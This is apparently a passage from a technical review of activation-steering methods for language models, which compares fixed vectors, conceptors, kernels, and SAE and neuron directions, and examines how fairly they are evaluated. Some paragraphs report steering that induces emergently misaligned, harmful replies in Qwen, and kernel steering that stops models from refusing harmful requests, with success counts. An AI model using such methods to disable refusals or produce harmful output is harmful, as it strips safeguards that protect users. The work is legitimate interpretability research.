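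Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2% of answers, which they treat as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't switch the answer. The two teams agree on the main measurements. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, their directions switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block.

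A second experiment, on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues would treat a direction as an explanation only if it also worked on facts it was not trained on.

### Activations that no prompt produces

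*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt could produce. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts produce only a countable set of activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, or at least leave gaps in it. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and a prompt could reproduce the result only if the steered activation landed exactly on another.

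Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation from one prompt almost surely doesn't equal an unsteered activation from another. They treat the squared distance g between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. They assume activation functions such as GELU, which make g real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which g is positive, which rules out the first case. An exact match therefore has probability zero when the weights are initialized from a standard random distribution, and an earlier result extends this to weights after any finite number of training steps.

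The proof covers random vectors and, under mild assumptions about the contrast prompts, difference-in-means vectors. We could choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem is of limited use because it concerns only exact matches. A random push a billionth as long as a normal steering vector would also almost surely miss every activation that a prompt can produce, yet it would have no noticeable effect. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. If an activation has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, it can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of about 2¹⁷ tokens, there are more prompts than that once prompts reach 1,928 tokens, so some must share an activation. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a prompt can reach a given steered activation on a real computer, and this counting argument doesn't settle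 it either. Mishra and colleagues leave both rounding and near matches to future work, although their tests gave similar results in a model with 4-bit weights.

Those tests are more informative about how far steering moves activations. They used three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts per vector. An algorithm called SipIt tried to recover each prompt from its activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered ones it found no match even for the first token. When it had to choose the token with the nearest activations at each position, it usually returned the original prompt. Steering had moved the activations well away from those of any candidate, but not towards those of a different prompt.

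SipIt covers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. This suggests that prompting and steering reached similar behaviour in different ways. However, adding many examples changes activations for many reasons, and total distance doesn't separate these changes from movement along the steering vector. Measuring that movement alone would better test whether the examples and the vector share a mechanism.

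Activations don't have to match exactly to produce similar behaviour. Akar's text suffixes only approximated the activations of a steered model, but they made the model answer in German almost as often as the steering vectors did. An activation that no prompt can reach can therefore lead to a reply that a prompt could easily have produced. The findings of Mishra and colleagues are a good reason not to treat a steered run as a sample of the model's normal behaviour, but they don't show that the model processes steered activations abnormally. Whether it does depends on how the later layers respond to nearby activations.

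### Whether averages are more natural than trained vectors

The theorem applies to averaged vectors as well as random ones, so it doesn't support the common view that a difference in means is natural and a gradient-trained vector is artificial. Africa defended a version of this view in a 2026 LessWrong post. According to Hewitt, the post gives intuitions for why differences in means should work, partly because they are natural in some sense. One argument for the view is that averaging leaves little room for error, because it uses only activations that the model produced on real text and doesn't adjust the vector to exploit quirks in the later layers.

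Hewitt finds some merit in Africa's intuition but doubts that averages lead to natural interventions. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object, and trained vectors steer better. Hewitt has a stake in this question because the evidence in the same note against the linear representation hypothesis comes from trained vectors. Hewitt argues that anyone who rejects this evidence as unnatural should define "natural" and defend the definition.

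The toy network helps to show what a definition of "natural" might involve. The difference between its activations for inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), the activation that an input of 5 produces. A vector trained to raise the output would instead follow the gradient, (0, 2, 1), which lies mostly along a coordinate that is dormant for both inputs and leads to activations that no input produces. Yet the gradient changes the output by 2.24 per unit of length, compared with 0.71 for the difference vector. Better steering is therefore not evidence that a vector is natural.

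The average works well here only because the network's activations lie on a straight line. If they lay on a circle, the average of several points would fall inside it, and adding the difference between two averages to a point on the circle would usually move it off the circle. Averages also include irrelevant features, such as the disconnected first entry in the toy network, which contributes half of the squared length of (4, 0, 4).

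Evidence from language models doesn't clearly favour either side. One possible standard is whether a direction tracks the concept in ordinary text. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that the difference in means was among the best at this, but the vector trained only on likelihood was close behind. Another standard is whether the direction matches what later parts of the model read. Makelov and colleagues trained a residual-stream direction that had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention, far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance. Some vectors trained on a single example also looked more natural than an averaged vector when judged by the likelihood of the resulting text.

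These standards can conflict, and some depend on the steering strength as well as the direction. Even a direction that tracks a concept perfectly in ordinary text will push activations outside their normal range if the steering is strong enough. A definition of the kind Hewitt asks for would therefore have to apply to a vector at a particular strength, and knowing the extraction method would not be enough to tell whether the vector meets it.

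## Whether one fixed direction is the right form

Adding one fixed vector makes most sense if more of a concept's vector produces more of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt takes these conditions from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which calls them intensity as scaling and composition as addition. In Olah's example, a model represents feedback in an informal style by adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informal writing. If a text is only probably about Monday, the Monday vector appears at a smaller scale.

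Neither expectation holds in general, which is a reason to consider richer interventions, such as one whose direction changes with the activation. To justify their extra complexity, these interventions should outperform the best single vector, but most studies compare them only with a difference-in-means vector.

### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt trained a single vector v that steers for four tasks, each at a different strength. Adding αᵢv steers for task i and none of the others. One task is to write with negative sentiment, which Hewitt chose because ordinary replies already lean positive. For example, the user asks for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop. A language model judges the replies.

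Hewitt again uses a likelihood loss with a KL penalty. For several tasks at once, a loss of this kind has the form

L(v) = Σᵢ [−log p(yᵢ | x, αᵢv) + λKLᵢ]

where yᵢ is a reply to prompt x that performs task i, p is the model's probability with αᵢv added, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The same v appears in every term, so gradient descent has to find one direction that serves all four tasks.

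In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task. Their sum steers the model toward a third task unrelated to either.

Hewitt concludes that people working on interpretability and safety should put their effort into strong evaluations rather than rely on the linear representation hypothesis. This is sound practical advice, because a label such as "negative sentiment vector" is incomplete without a steering strength, and testing two vectors separately doesn't show what their sum will do.

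However, Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and gradient descent had thousands of entries to adjust. The experiments don't show how often a vector extracted for one concept has the same problem. Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear and, in the dispute over naturalness, defends using trained vectors. Two studies that Hewitt cites, from 2024 and 2026, are more direct evidence about ordinary vectors. Both found it difficult to steer reliably for several concepts at once, though both offer ways to make it more reliable.

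### A theory of steering strength

Less contrived vectors can also have different effects at different strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of a difference-in-means vector as the steering strength α grows, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another concept. The model stores a vector h for each context, with no layers to compute it, and a linear map turns h into token scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the trained model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

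Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Scores are log-probabilities plus a constant, so adding v raises the score of z by M(z), apart from a shift that all tokens share. The steered probabilities are then

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) exp(αM(z))

Suppose that we steer toward joy, and the next token can be "table", "happy" or "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 2 and 3. If the starting probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula gives these percentages:

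| Strength α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 37.7 | 11.4 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 49.9 | 41.0 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 30.7 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 100.0 |

As steering gets stronger, a token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average of M across tokens. Steering also raises that average, so the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, a pattern Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a bump. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The total probability of the target concept keeps growing along an S-shaped curve, even while individual words such as "happy" become less likely.

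The theory also predicts the damage to the model's general performance. For small α, the loss on the training data rises by

½α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is over the next tokens that the unsteered model would predict. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes overall performance worse. This holds for a perfect model on its own training data, but a real model can still improve at a particular task, as Qwen3.5-0.8B did at mathematics when an edit stopped it from looping.

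This simple model also offers another way to read Hewitt's results. Every token's score is a linear function of α, but the most likely token changes from "table" to "happy" to "ecstatic" as α changes, because it depends on how the scores compare. One direction can therefore favour different outcomes at different steering strengths without any nonlinear processing.

The sum of two steering vectors can also produce an outcome that neither vector produces alone, even when their effects on the scores simply add. Suppose that v₁ raises the score of outcome 1 by 10 and of outcome 3 by 7, while v₂ raises outcome 2 by 10 and outcome 3 by 7. If all three start with equal scores, outcome 1 has the highest score under v₁ and outcome 2 has the highest under v₂. Under v₁ + v₂, outcome 3 has the highest score because it rises by 14, while the other two rise by 10 each.

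Hewitt describes the experiments as evidence of "highly non-linear processing of activation directions". They show that a vector that steers for a task need not represent that task alone. But we can't tell from the final behaviour whether the later layers transformed the vectors or just added up their hidden contributions. Competition is a weaker explanation when the outcomes can occur together, as negative sentiment can with many other properties of a reply. One way to find out would be to plot the log-odds between competing tokens at the same position against α. Straight lines would suggest competition, and curves that bend or reverse would suggest nonlinear processing.

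### Strength in real models

Real transformers differ from the simple model most clearly at high strengths. Each layer normalises the activation it reads, so the later layers' contributions stay bounded while αv keeps growing. Eventually the final activation points almost exactly along v, so the model makes the same prediction for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the token scores approach this limit, so the loss must level off, whereas it would keep rising in the simple model, which has no normalisation.

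They tested their predictions on 11 language models, with vectors for 12 traits and topics such as joy, evil and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts with each concept, and another 500 texts served as the contrast. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

The next-token probabilities also showed the bump. At a strength of 200, a few tokens dominated, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The main plots include only tokens among the most likely at this strength, so they don't show how common bumps are across the whole vocabulary.

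For whole replies, a language model judged whether the concept was present in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, but at some layers and strengths, punctuation became the most likely token, and the concept faded as the text became incoherent.

Another mismatch matters more for interpreting a vector. In theory, the tokens with the highest M should become the most likely at high strength. This was true when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where most people steer. At those layers, the theory describes the shape of the response but doesn't identify which tokens become most likely, so the layers after the edit must change the vector's effect, and competition between outputs can't fully explain it.

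A behaviour can also seem to vanish at high steering strength because the text has become unreadable. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added the resulting vector to the original model at layers 0 to 15 and gave the steered model 313 harmful requests.

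The share of replies that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. It fell because most replies became incoherent, not because the model became safe again. Only 63 replies were coherent at a strength of 3, and 40 of those were harmful. At a strength of 5, only four were coherent.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching only below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss within a fixed limit. The strength at which each bump occurs depends on the prompt, so even this search won't find one strength that is best for every input.

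### Letting the activation change the push

The smallest step beyond a fixed vector is to keep its direction and let the activation set the strength:

h′ = h + (s · h)v

GPT-6 Astra's edit to stop looping has this form, and Wang and colleagues call s a "sensing vector" when they train it.

Adding a fixed vector turns short activations further than long ones. A vector of length 50 turns a perpendicular activation of length 50 by 45 degrees, but one of length 200 by only 14. Spherical steering instead rotates activations toward the concept vector by a chosen angle and leaves their length unchanged. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, this and a few additional tricks improve results on several benchmarks, but earlier work had not properly tested whether the length must stay exactly constant.

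A low-rank edit also lets the direction vary, within a small set of directions. We can write it as

h′ = h + A(Bh + c)

where the matrix A has only a few columns, B measures the activation, and c is a constant. The added vector is always a combination of A's columns. Such an edit can do things that no fixed vector can. For example, it can move activations at −1 and 1 along some axis to 0, whereas a fixed vector would shift both the same way.

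*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* (2024) tested an edit that depends on the activation, using artificial classification tasks. The edit did better than a fixed vector when the task needed a more complex transformation or the activations were confined to a restricted space. On easy tasks, it needed more data to do as well. In language models, the advantage may be modest when both kinds of edit are estimated well. On AxBench's concepts, LoReFT, which also depends on the activation, did only slightly better than a single vector when both were trained with the RePS loss.

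Cao and colleagues use "low-rank" in a different sense. They project their steering vector onto a subspace with k dimensions, restore its original length, and add the result at layers 22 to 25 with a strength of 3. The result is still one fixed vector at each layer, so the experiment tests how much of the original vector a small subspace can replace, not whether a richer form works better.

| Vector | Harmful and coherent replies (%) |
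|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.0 |
| Rank 2 | 3.8 |
| Rank 3 | 7.0 |
| Rank 5 | 8.6 |
| Rank 7 | 9.9 |
| Rank 10 | 13.4 |
| Rank 15 | 13.1 |
| Without projection | 33.6 |

Because the effect stops growing at about rank 10, Cao and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. The last row makes this hard to accept, since even the best projection produced only 40% as many harmful replies as the full vector. The size of the gap is uncertain because the full vector scored 23.3% in their main experiment with the same listed settings, but that is still much higher than the score of any projection.

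### Conceptor matrices

Conceptors go further and replace the vector with a full matrix. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, collect activations while a model performs a task and compute

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the average of hhᵀ over those activations, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. Steering replaces each activation h with βCh, where β sets the overall scale.

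The matrix keeps the directions in which the task's activations are large and shrinks the others. If the average squared activation along one of R's main axes is λ, the conceptor multiplies that component by λ/(λ + a⁻²), where a is the aperture. Postmus and Abreu usually found that an aperture of 0.1 worked best, which makes a⁻² equal to 100. A component with λ = 900 then keeps 90% of its size, while one with λ = 1 keeps about 1%.

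They tested conceptors on simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. The comparison vector was the average activation on examples of the task. They also tried a centred version, which subtracts a more general average and so comes closer to a difference in means. These are the accuracies (%) for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Average vector | Centred vector | Conceptor |
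|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Capital cities | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Each figure is the best result over all layers and settings. Conceptors had one more setting to tune, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 18 to 25 points on three of the tasks. However, a conceptor is much larger than a steering vector, containing about 16.8 million numbers for activations with 4,096 entries. Postmus and Abreu also left the effect on the model's other abilities for future work, which is an important omission for a method that shrinks most of the activation.

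Conceptors offer an alternative to adding vectors when we want to combine two tasks. The AND of two conceptors is

(C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The AND of two conceptors mainly preserves the components that both tasks use. If both conceptors keep 90% of a component, their AND keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, the AND keeps just under 10%, while a plain average would keep 50%.

On three combined tasks, the AND of two conceptors did better than the average of two steering vectors. For translating into French and giving the opposite, the AND also did better than a vector extracted from examples of the combined task. This suggests that averaging was a poor way to combine these vectors, but it doesn't show that a single trained vector would have failed.

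### Directions that change from point to point

A conceptor applies the same matrix everywhere. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, allow the direction to vary nonlinearly with the activation. Their method uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two activations are. It scores an activation x by its average similarity to the wanted examples bⱼ minus its average similarity to the unwanted examples aᵢ:

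Π(x) = meanⱼ k(x, bⱼ) − meanᵢ k(x, aᵢ)

Steering moves x a fixed distance in the direction that raises Π fastest. With the linear kernel x · y, that direction is the same at every x. It is the average of the bⱼ minus the average of the aᵢ, so the method reduces to the difference in means.

With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), each wanted example pulls x toward itself and each unwanted example pushes x away, with more weight on nearby examples. Suppose the unwanted activations are at 0 on a line and the wanted ones form two groups, at −2 and 2. The difference in means is zero, so it can't steer. With σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel moves an activation at 0.5 toward 2 and one at −0.5 toward −2.

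More generally, with a linear kernel, the score can detect only a difference between the averages of the two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero everywhere only if the distributions are identical.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested six behaviours with two-answer questions, using a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour being tested. They used 50 questions per behaviour to choose the layer, strength and kernel, and another 50 to measure the probability of the desired answer. General ability is the average score on five short benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

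| Model and measure | Unsteered | Difference in means | Gaussian kernel | Kernel chosen for each behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, desired answer | 21.8 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general ability | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B, desired answer | 31.7 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 81.3 |
| Mistral 7B, general ability | 69.7 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

In Gemma, the kernel chosen for each behaviour gained three points on the desired answer but lost more in general ability. The clustering method from *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* did slightly better, with 84.4% on the desired answer and 59.7% on general ability. In Mistral, kernels improved both measures, but nearly half of the gain came from one behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards, where the desired answer's probability rose from 43.8% to 83.9%.

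Much of Mistral's gain also depended on choosing the right kernel, and there is no general rule for choosing it. Abdullaev and colleagues' default, the Gaussian kernel, improved on the difference in means by only two points in Gemma and four in Mistral.

They also measured how well the method stops models from refusing harmful requests. It matched the difference in means in Llama 3.1 8B, at 94 of 100 requests, and beat it by 5 in Qwen2.5 7B and 10 in Gemma 2 9B. But when they approximated the kernel using 64 of the 256 example activations, the number fell from 96 to 22 in Qwen and from 94 to 3 in Llama, even after they chose the layer and strength again. On the two-answer questions, the same approximation did about as well as the exact method, and better on some behaviours. It is unclear why the approximation failed so badly on refusal.

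These results show that a kernel can improve on the difference in means, but they don't show whether the improvement requires a direction that changes with the activation. A single vector trained on the output might match the kernel's results.

### Vectors built from SAE directions

Another approach uses one fixed vector but builds it from parts with known meanings, such as SAE directions. Single SAE directions scored below the difference in means on AxBench. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead chooses a combination of SAE directions by solving an explicit optimisation problem.

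Morise describes a set of texts by how often each SAE direction is active on it. The distance between two sets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over all directions. For a single direction, this measures how much we learn about which set a text came from by seeing whether the direction is active. The goal is to move the model's usual activity closer to its activity on texts with the desired behaviour.

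For small changes, the divergence is approximately a constant plus

tᵀz + ½zᵀQz

where z lists the amounts of each SAE direction to add. The vector t gives the immediate benefit of each direction, and Q describes how the benefits diminish and overlap. For a chosen set of directions, the best amounts are z = −Q⁻¹t, using only the entries of Q and t for that set.

Because of the overlap, a second direction can add little. Let t = (−1, −1), and let Q have 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Either direction alone lowers the divergence by at most 0.5, and both together lower it by at most 0.556, because they have nearly the same effect. A method that ranked directions separately would rate the two as equally valuable.

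There are too many combinations of 65,536 directions to try them all, so Morise's method adds one direction at a time. At each step, it chooses the direction that lowers the divergence most after readjusting the others. It skips directions that would move the activity too far from the activity on a broader set of texts. The amounts are optimal for the selected directions, but another selection might be better. The calculation predicts the effect of a push by passing it back through the SAE, so it doesn't include the model's later layers.

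Morise tested the method by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one question about a topic and using a steering vector to control the kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence, implementation or alternatives. Another model classified the questions and scored their fluency. At its best strength, steering produced the intended kind more than 90% of the time for four of the seven kinds and roughly 60–70% of the time for the other three. The method beat Zhao and colleagues' filtered difference in means on six of the seven kinds.

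Fluency fell at higher strengths, soonest for questions about causes and evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors made from 100 SAE directions beat a written instruction on five of the seven kinds of question. This comparison may favour steering, because Qwen3.6-27B, which judged the results, also filtered the texts from which Morise built the vectors. The vectors could therefore reflect how the judge classifies each kind of question, an advantage the written instruction lacked.

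### Neurons as steering vectors

An SAE is a separate network whose directions depend on how it was trained. The model's own neurons also provide directions, with no extra training. Each feed-forward neuron writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

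Shone (Anthropic Fellows Program) and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and a method for reading what their output vectors contribute. This required no further training or labelled examples. The chosen vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, which is a stronger result than beating a difference in means. The experimenter also knows which part of the model each vector comes from.

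Researchers had largely moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), examines what neurons output instead. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Steering depends on a neuron's output because the experimenter adds its output vector directly.

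The *Neuron Persona Library* is a much broader test of single neurons. It adds the output vector of each of the 442,368 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-8B, one at a time and in both directions, and asks the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when steered with one neuron in layer 7.

These pushes were strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical activation length. The library used weaker ones only when the reply was incoherent. When 580 of the clearest cases were repeated in three ways, 536 gave the same persona. But the tests used only one question, and a language model assigned all the labels. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to neurons.

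### Parts of a sum and causes of an effect

Sensible labels for the parts of a steering vector, like those for some of the SAE directions in the slang vector, don't tell us which parts change the model's behaviour. Let

v = 3d₁ + d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length one. The first part makes up 90% of the vector's squared length. If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of d₁ and by 2 for each unit of d₂, the first part contributes 0.3 and the second contributes 2. The smaller part then causes 87% of the effect.

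*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a refusal direction using two SAE directions. Two algorithms for finding short sums of SAE directions chose the same pair, and taking the difference between the average SAE activities on harmful and harmless texts also gave that pair. This agreement is good evidence that the pair is a stable description of the refusal direction within that SAE, but it doesn't show whether either direction causes refusal. To find that out, we would have to add or remove each one and watch the model's replies.

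Using neurons doesn't avoid the problem either. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer, three times the number of entries in its activations, so there are many ways to write an extracted vector as a weighted sum of their output vectors. When the model processes ordinary text, each neuron's activity determines how much of its output vector the model adds. A vector added from outside has no neuron activities to identify one of these sums.

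Experiments on individual parts can also give different answers. The table shows three simple cases in which a vector with two parts has a total effect of 2.

| How the parts work | Both parts | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The effect needs both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a steering vector's effect needs both of its parts, testing each one alone would make both look useless. If either part is enough, removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary. An experimenter therefore needs to test each part alone and also test the vector with each part removed. For a vector with ten parts, that takes 20 experiments, compared with 1,023 for every possible combination. Those 20 can still miss effects that appear only in certain groups of parts.

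## What a claim of a better direction would have to show

Someone who claims to have found a better steering vector may mean that the vector beats the known alternatives, that hardly any vector could beat it, or that it divides into meaningful parts. Each claim needs its own experiments, and published comparisons have often gone wrong because they left out one they needed.

In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers mostly tested each method on its own datasets, where it did well, and used multiple-choice questions instead of free text. They described an evaluation by Pres and colleagues that used free text, a common scale across behaviours and proper baselines. In that evaluation, Contrastive Activation Addition was less effective on several behaviours than earlier papers had reported. Another team compared two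 kinds of vector made from worked examples. One did well on tasks such as translation but pushed sentiment the wrong way, so its success depended heavily on the tasks chosen.

The review called for shared benchmarks, reports of lost performance, nonlinear methods, and a theory of when steering works. AxBench followed in early 2025, but a shared benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### How tuning can change the winner

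Suppose a team wants to make a model's replies informal and compares a new steering vector with the difference-in-means vector. The team measures success as the share of replies that are informal and still answer the question, and side effects as the percentage points of accuracy lost on unrelated questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Strength | Difference in means, success (%) | Difference in means, cost | New vector, success (%) | New vector, cost |
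|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 44 | 1 |
| 2 | 52 | 3 | 61 | 3 |
| 3 | 68 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 | 41 | 15 | 22 | 20 |

If the team tunes its own vector and leaves the difference in means at a strength of 1, the new vector wins 61% to 30%. It also wins if both have a strength of 1 or both have a strength of 2. But if the team tunes both, the difference in means wins 68% to 61%. The new vector may simply be longer, so it takes effect and does damage at lower strengths.

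Even in the tuned comparison, the better vector depends on how large a loss the team can accept. The new vector is better, by 61% to 52%, if the team can accept a loss of only 3 points, but the difference in means is better if it can accept 6. A claim of "better" therefore needs a stated objective, including the acceptable loss, and the results at every strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a real case in which moderate strengths improved some methods' scores on TruthfulQA, but larger ones could lower their scores on UltraFeedback, a test of reply quality.

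The choice of vector also needs tuning when a method offers many candidates. AxBench ranked SAE directions below the difference in means, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used poorly chosen directions. They boosted each direction on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of the words associated with it. They then kept only the directions with a large effect. These are the AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B:

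| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, run again without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, run again with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, as AxBench reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

With selection, SAE directions beat the difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 came from rerunning the test, before any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. The other methods' scores came from the original run, so the comparison at layer 31 is unreliable. Selection also removed concepts whose SAE directions had little effect, while the other methods were tested on every concept.

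Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled SAE directions using post tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each direction and label. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several sites but stayed below prompting. Prompting scores also rose, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. A method's score can therefore depend on how the experimenter words the concepts. The judge also sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that clearly matched the label, which added more noise.

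### Equal conditions for every method

The closest thing so far to a fair comparison is SteerScope, a set of tests that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 72 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. They tested most vectors at 14 strengths and plotted the effect on the concept against the average of 11 kinds of damage, including loss of fluency and mathematical accuracy and changes in social bias.

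No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. This result depends on weighting the 11 measures equally, and some methods did beat prompting on individual measures. Even so, it shows why a new method should be compared with prompting, and why a high AxBench score isn't enough, since AxBench leaves out most of these kinds of damage.

The experiment also shows why a comparison of estimators must keep the form fixed. Heyman and Vandeputte designed A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, to imitate prompting. It trains a direction at every layer and computes the strength at each token from the activations. On English instructions in the 2-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, while its single-layer version raised it by 0.78. Much of A-PSR's lead over single vectors may therefore come from its form.

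Comparing methods at the same layer can also be unfair. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, because the designers of three of the methods had used it. Other methods might have done better at other layers, and layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. *SteeringSafety* (2025) allowed five methods to use different layers, and their best layers for one behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B ranged from 11 to 25. A good comparison would therefore report results both at a common layer and at each method's best layer, after equally thorough searches.

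Shortcuts in the search can also favour one method. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the discriminability index d′ to predict the best layer, which cuts the number of steered runs from 110 to 5. The predicted layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer for vectors averaged over all tokens, but only 33% for vectors taken from the last token. If a team used this shortcut for both, the last-token vectors would look worse than they are.

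Xenos and colleagues are more open about tuning in their tests of the covariance method, which removes nuisance directions. When they tuned its settings for each task, it beat every other activation method in all 12 comparisons. It still won 11 with one of its two extra settings fixed, and 10 with both fixed. Its lead doesn't depend entirely on tuning, although tuning for each concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points on AxBench, where its lead over the strongest rival was 0.28 to 0.32. They also had people rate some of the replies, which guards against a method that scores well only with the automatic judge.

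### New inputs and new models

A vector can keep its effect on new prompts while its side effects grow. Yang and colleagues took 50 of their 500 concepts and tested the methods on instructions in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. "Relevance lost" measures how much less directly the replies addressed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much the combined AxBench score improved in the other languages, as a percentage of the improvement in English.

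| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
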